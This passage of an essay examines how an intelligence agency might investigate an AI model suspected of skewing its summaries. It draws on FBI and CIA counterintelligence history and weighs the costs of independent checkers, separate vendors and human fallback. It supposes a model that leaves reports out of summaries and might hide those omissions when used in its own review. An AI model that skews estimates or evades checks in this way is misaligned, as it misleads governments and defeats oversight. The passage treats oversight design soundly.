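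The agency must also find out what people did with the products. For example, a defence ministry may have ordered more interceptors, or an ally may have changed its own estimate. Graves points out that a vendor can repair the model but cannot recall an intelligence estimate or reopen a judgement shared with another government.

Choosing the reviewers is harder. The FBI's 2003 rule barred employees from investigations in which they were suspects. Applied to AI, the rule would exclude every copy of the model, and probably other models built on the same base. The analysts who signed the original products can explain what they did, but they should not lead the review, because they would have to admit their own mistakes.

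The exclusion also has to cover routine tasks such as searching the archive. Reviewers have to search there for reports that the model left out of its summaries, and a search tool that runs on the same model may leave them out again. Reviewers could use a different vendor's model to find likely reports and then read the originals themselves. This is possible only if the agency has kept the originals and still employs people who can work from them.

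The suspect model is still useful as evidence. The agency can give archived versions of it the same raw reports and see when the skew first appears, a test the Ames team did not have. If the skew began with an update in January, the inventory starts two months too late.

### What independence costs

Each of these precautions takes time. If an agency produces 100 AI-assisted papers a day and a person spends an hour checking each one, the agency needs at least 12 full-time reviewers, and every paper arrives later.

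A check may become a formality if there are too few reviewers. In the 1990s, Justice Department lawyers were supposed to review the FBI's applications for secret surveillance. They had so many applications to draft that they rarely questioned what the FBI told them, and many of the applications inspectors examined omitted critical facts. The law changed and the lawyers gained more access, but in 2007 the head of their office still described the volume of work as "staggering".

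Separation can also keep useful information from the people who need it. Before late 2002, officials believed the law largely prevented the department's espionage prosecutors from advising the FBI until a prosecution was almost certain. Investigators therefore worked without much of the legal criticism that might have exposed a weak case. Many FBI agents also kept sensitive information out of the bureau's case system because they considered it too insecure. An AI model that can see only missile files will not notice that a supplier's name also appears in the trade files. A person or system with wider access has to look for such connections, and becomes a new point of concentrated trust.

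The most serious drawback is paralysis, the kind critics blamed on Angleton. Deutch tried to prevent another overreaction by insisting that the CIA still needed officers willing to take risks. An organisation that suspended its model after every odd result would soon lose most of the model's benefit, and its staff might stop reporting odd results.

Finally, the independent model may be worse. Suppose the best model makes a mistake in 2 per cent of its summaries and the alternative in 6 per cent. Over 10,000 summaries, the agency would accept mistakes in 400 more summaries to avoid depending on the best model.

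### When one model is much better

Those 400 mistakes are nearly certain, while the hidden fault may not exist. Switching models to remove a 2.5 per cent chance of a joint failure, the figure in the earlier illustration, would be worthwhile only if that failure did more harm than 16,000 ordinary mistakes. A skewed estimate that leads a government into a war could easily do that much harm, but a biased summary of staff meetings could not.

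A single model has other advantages. Security staff can learn one system thoroughly, and a fault found in one copy can be fixed in all. Using five vendors would give a hostile state five companies to attack. An agency that refuses the best model may also understand the world less well than an opponent that uses it. Graves thinks the American debate has focused too much on the speed of adoption and too little on trust, but speed still matters if the better model would give earlier warning of an attack.

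These arguments apply more strongly to doing the work than to checking it. An agency can have the best model write its summaries and a weaker, unrelated one compare them with the original reports, which is often easier. The weaker model will raise more false alarms and miss subtle errors, but its mistakes will not reach readers directly unless it also rewrites the text. This arrangement is less useful if the main model's reasoning is too hard for the checker, or any person, to follow.

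An agency that accepts the risk can still prepare for a failure. It could have a few analysts write one estimate each month from the raw reports without the model, and compare it with the model's version. The analysts would be slower and sometimes wrong, but the agency would have people who knew how to do the work if it had to switch the model off.
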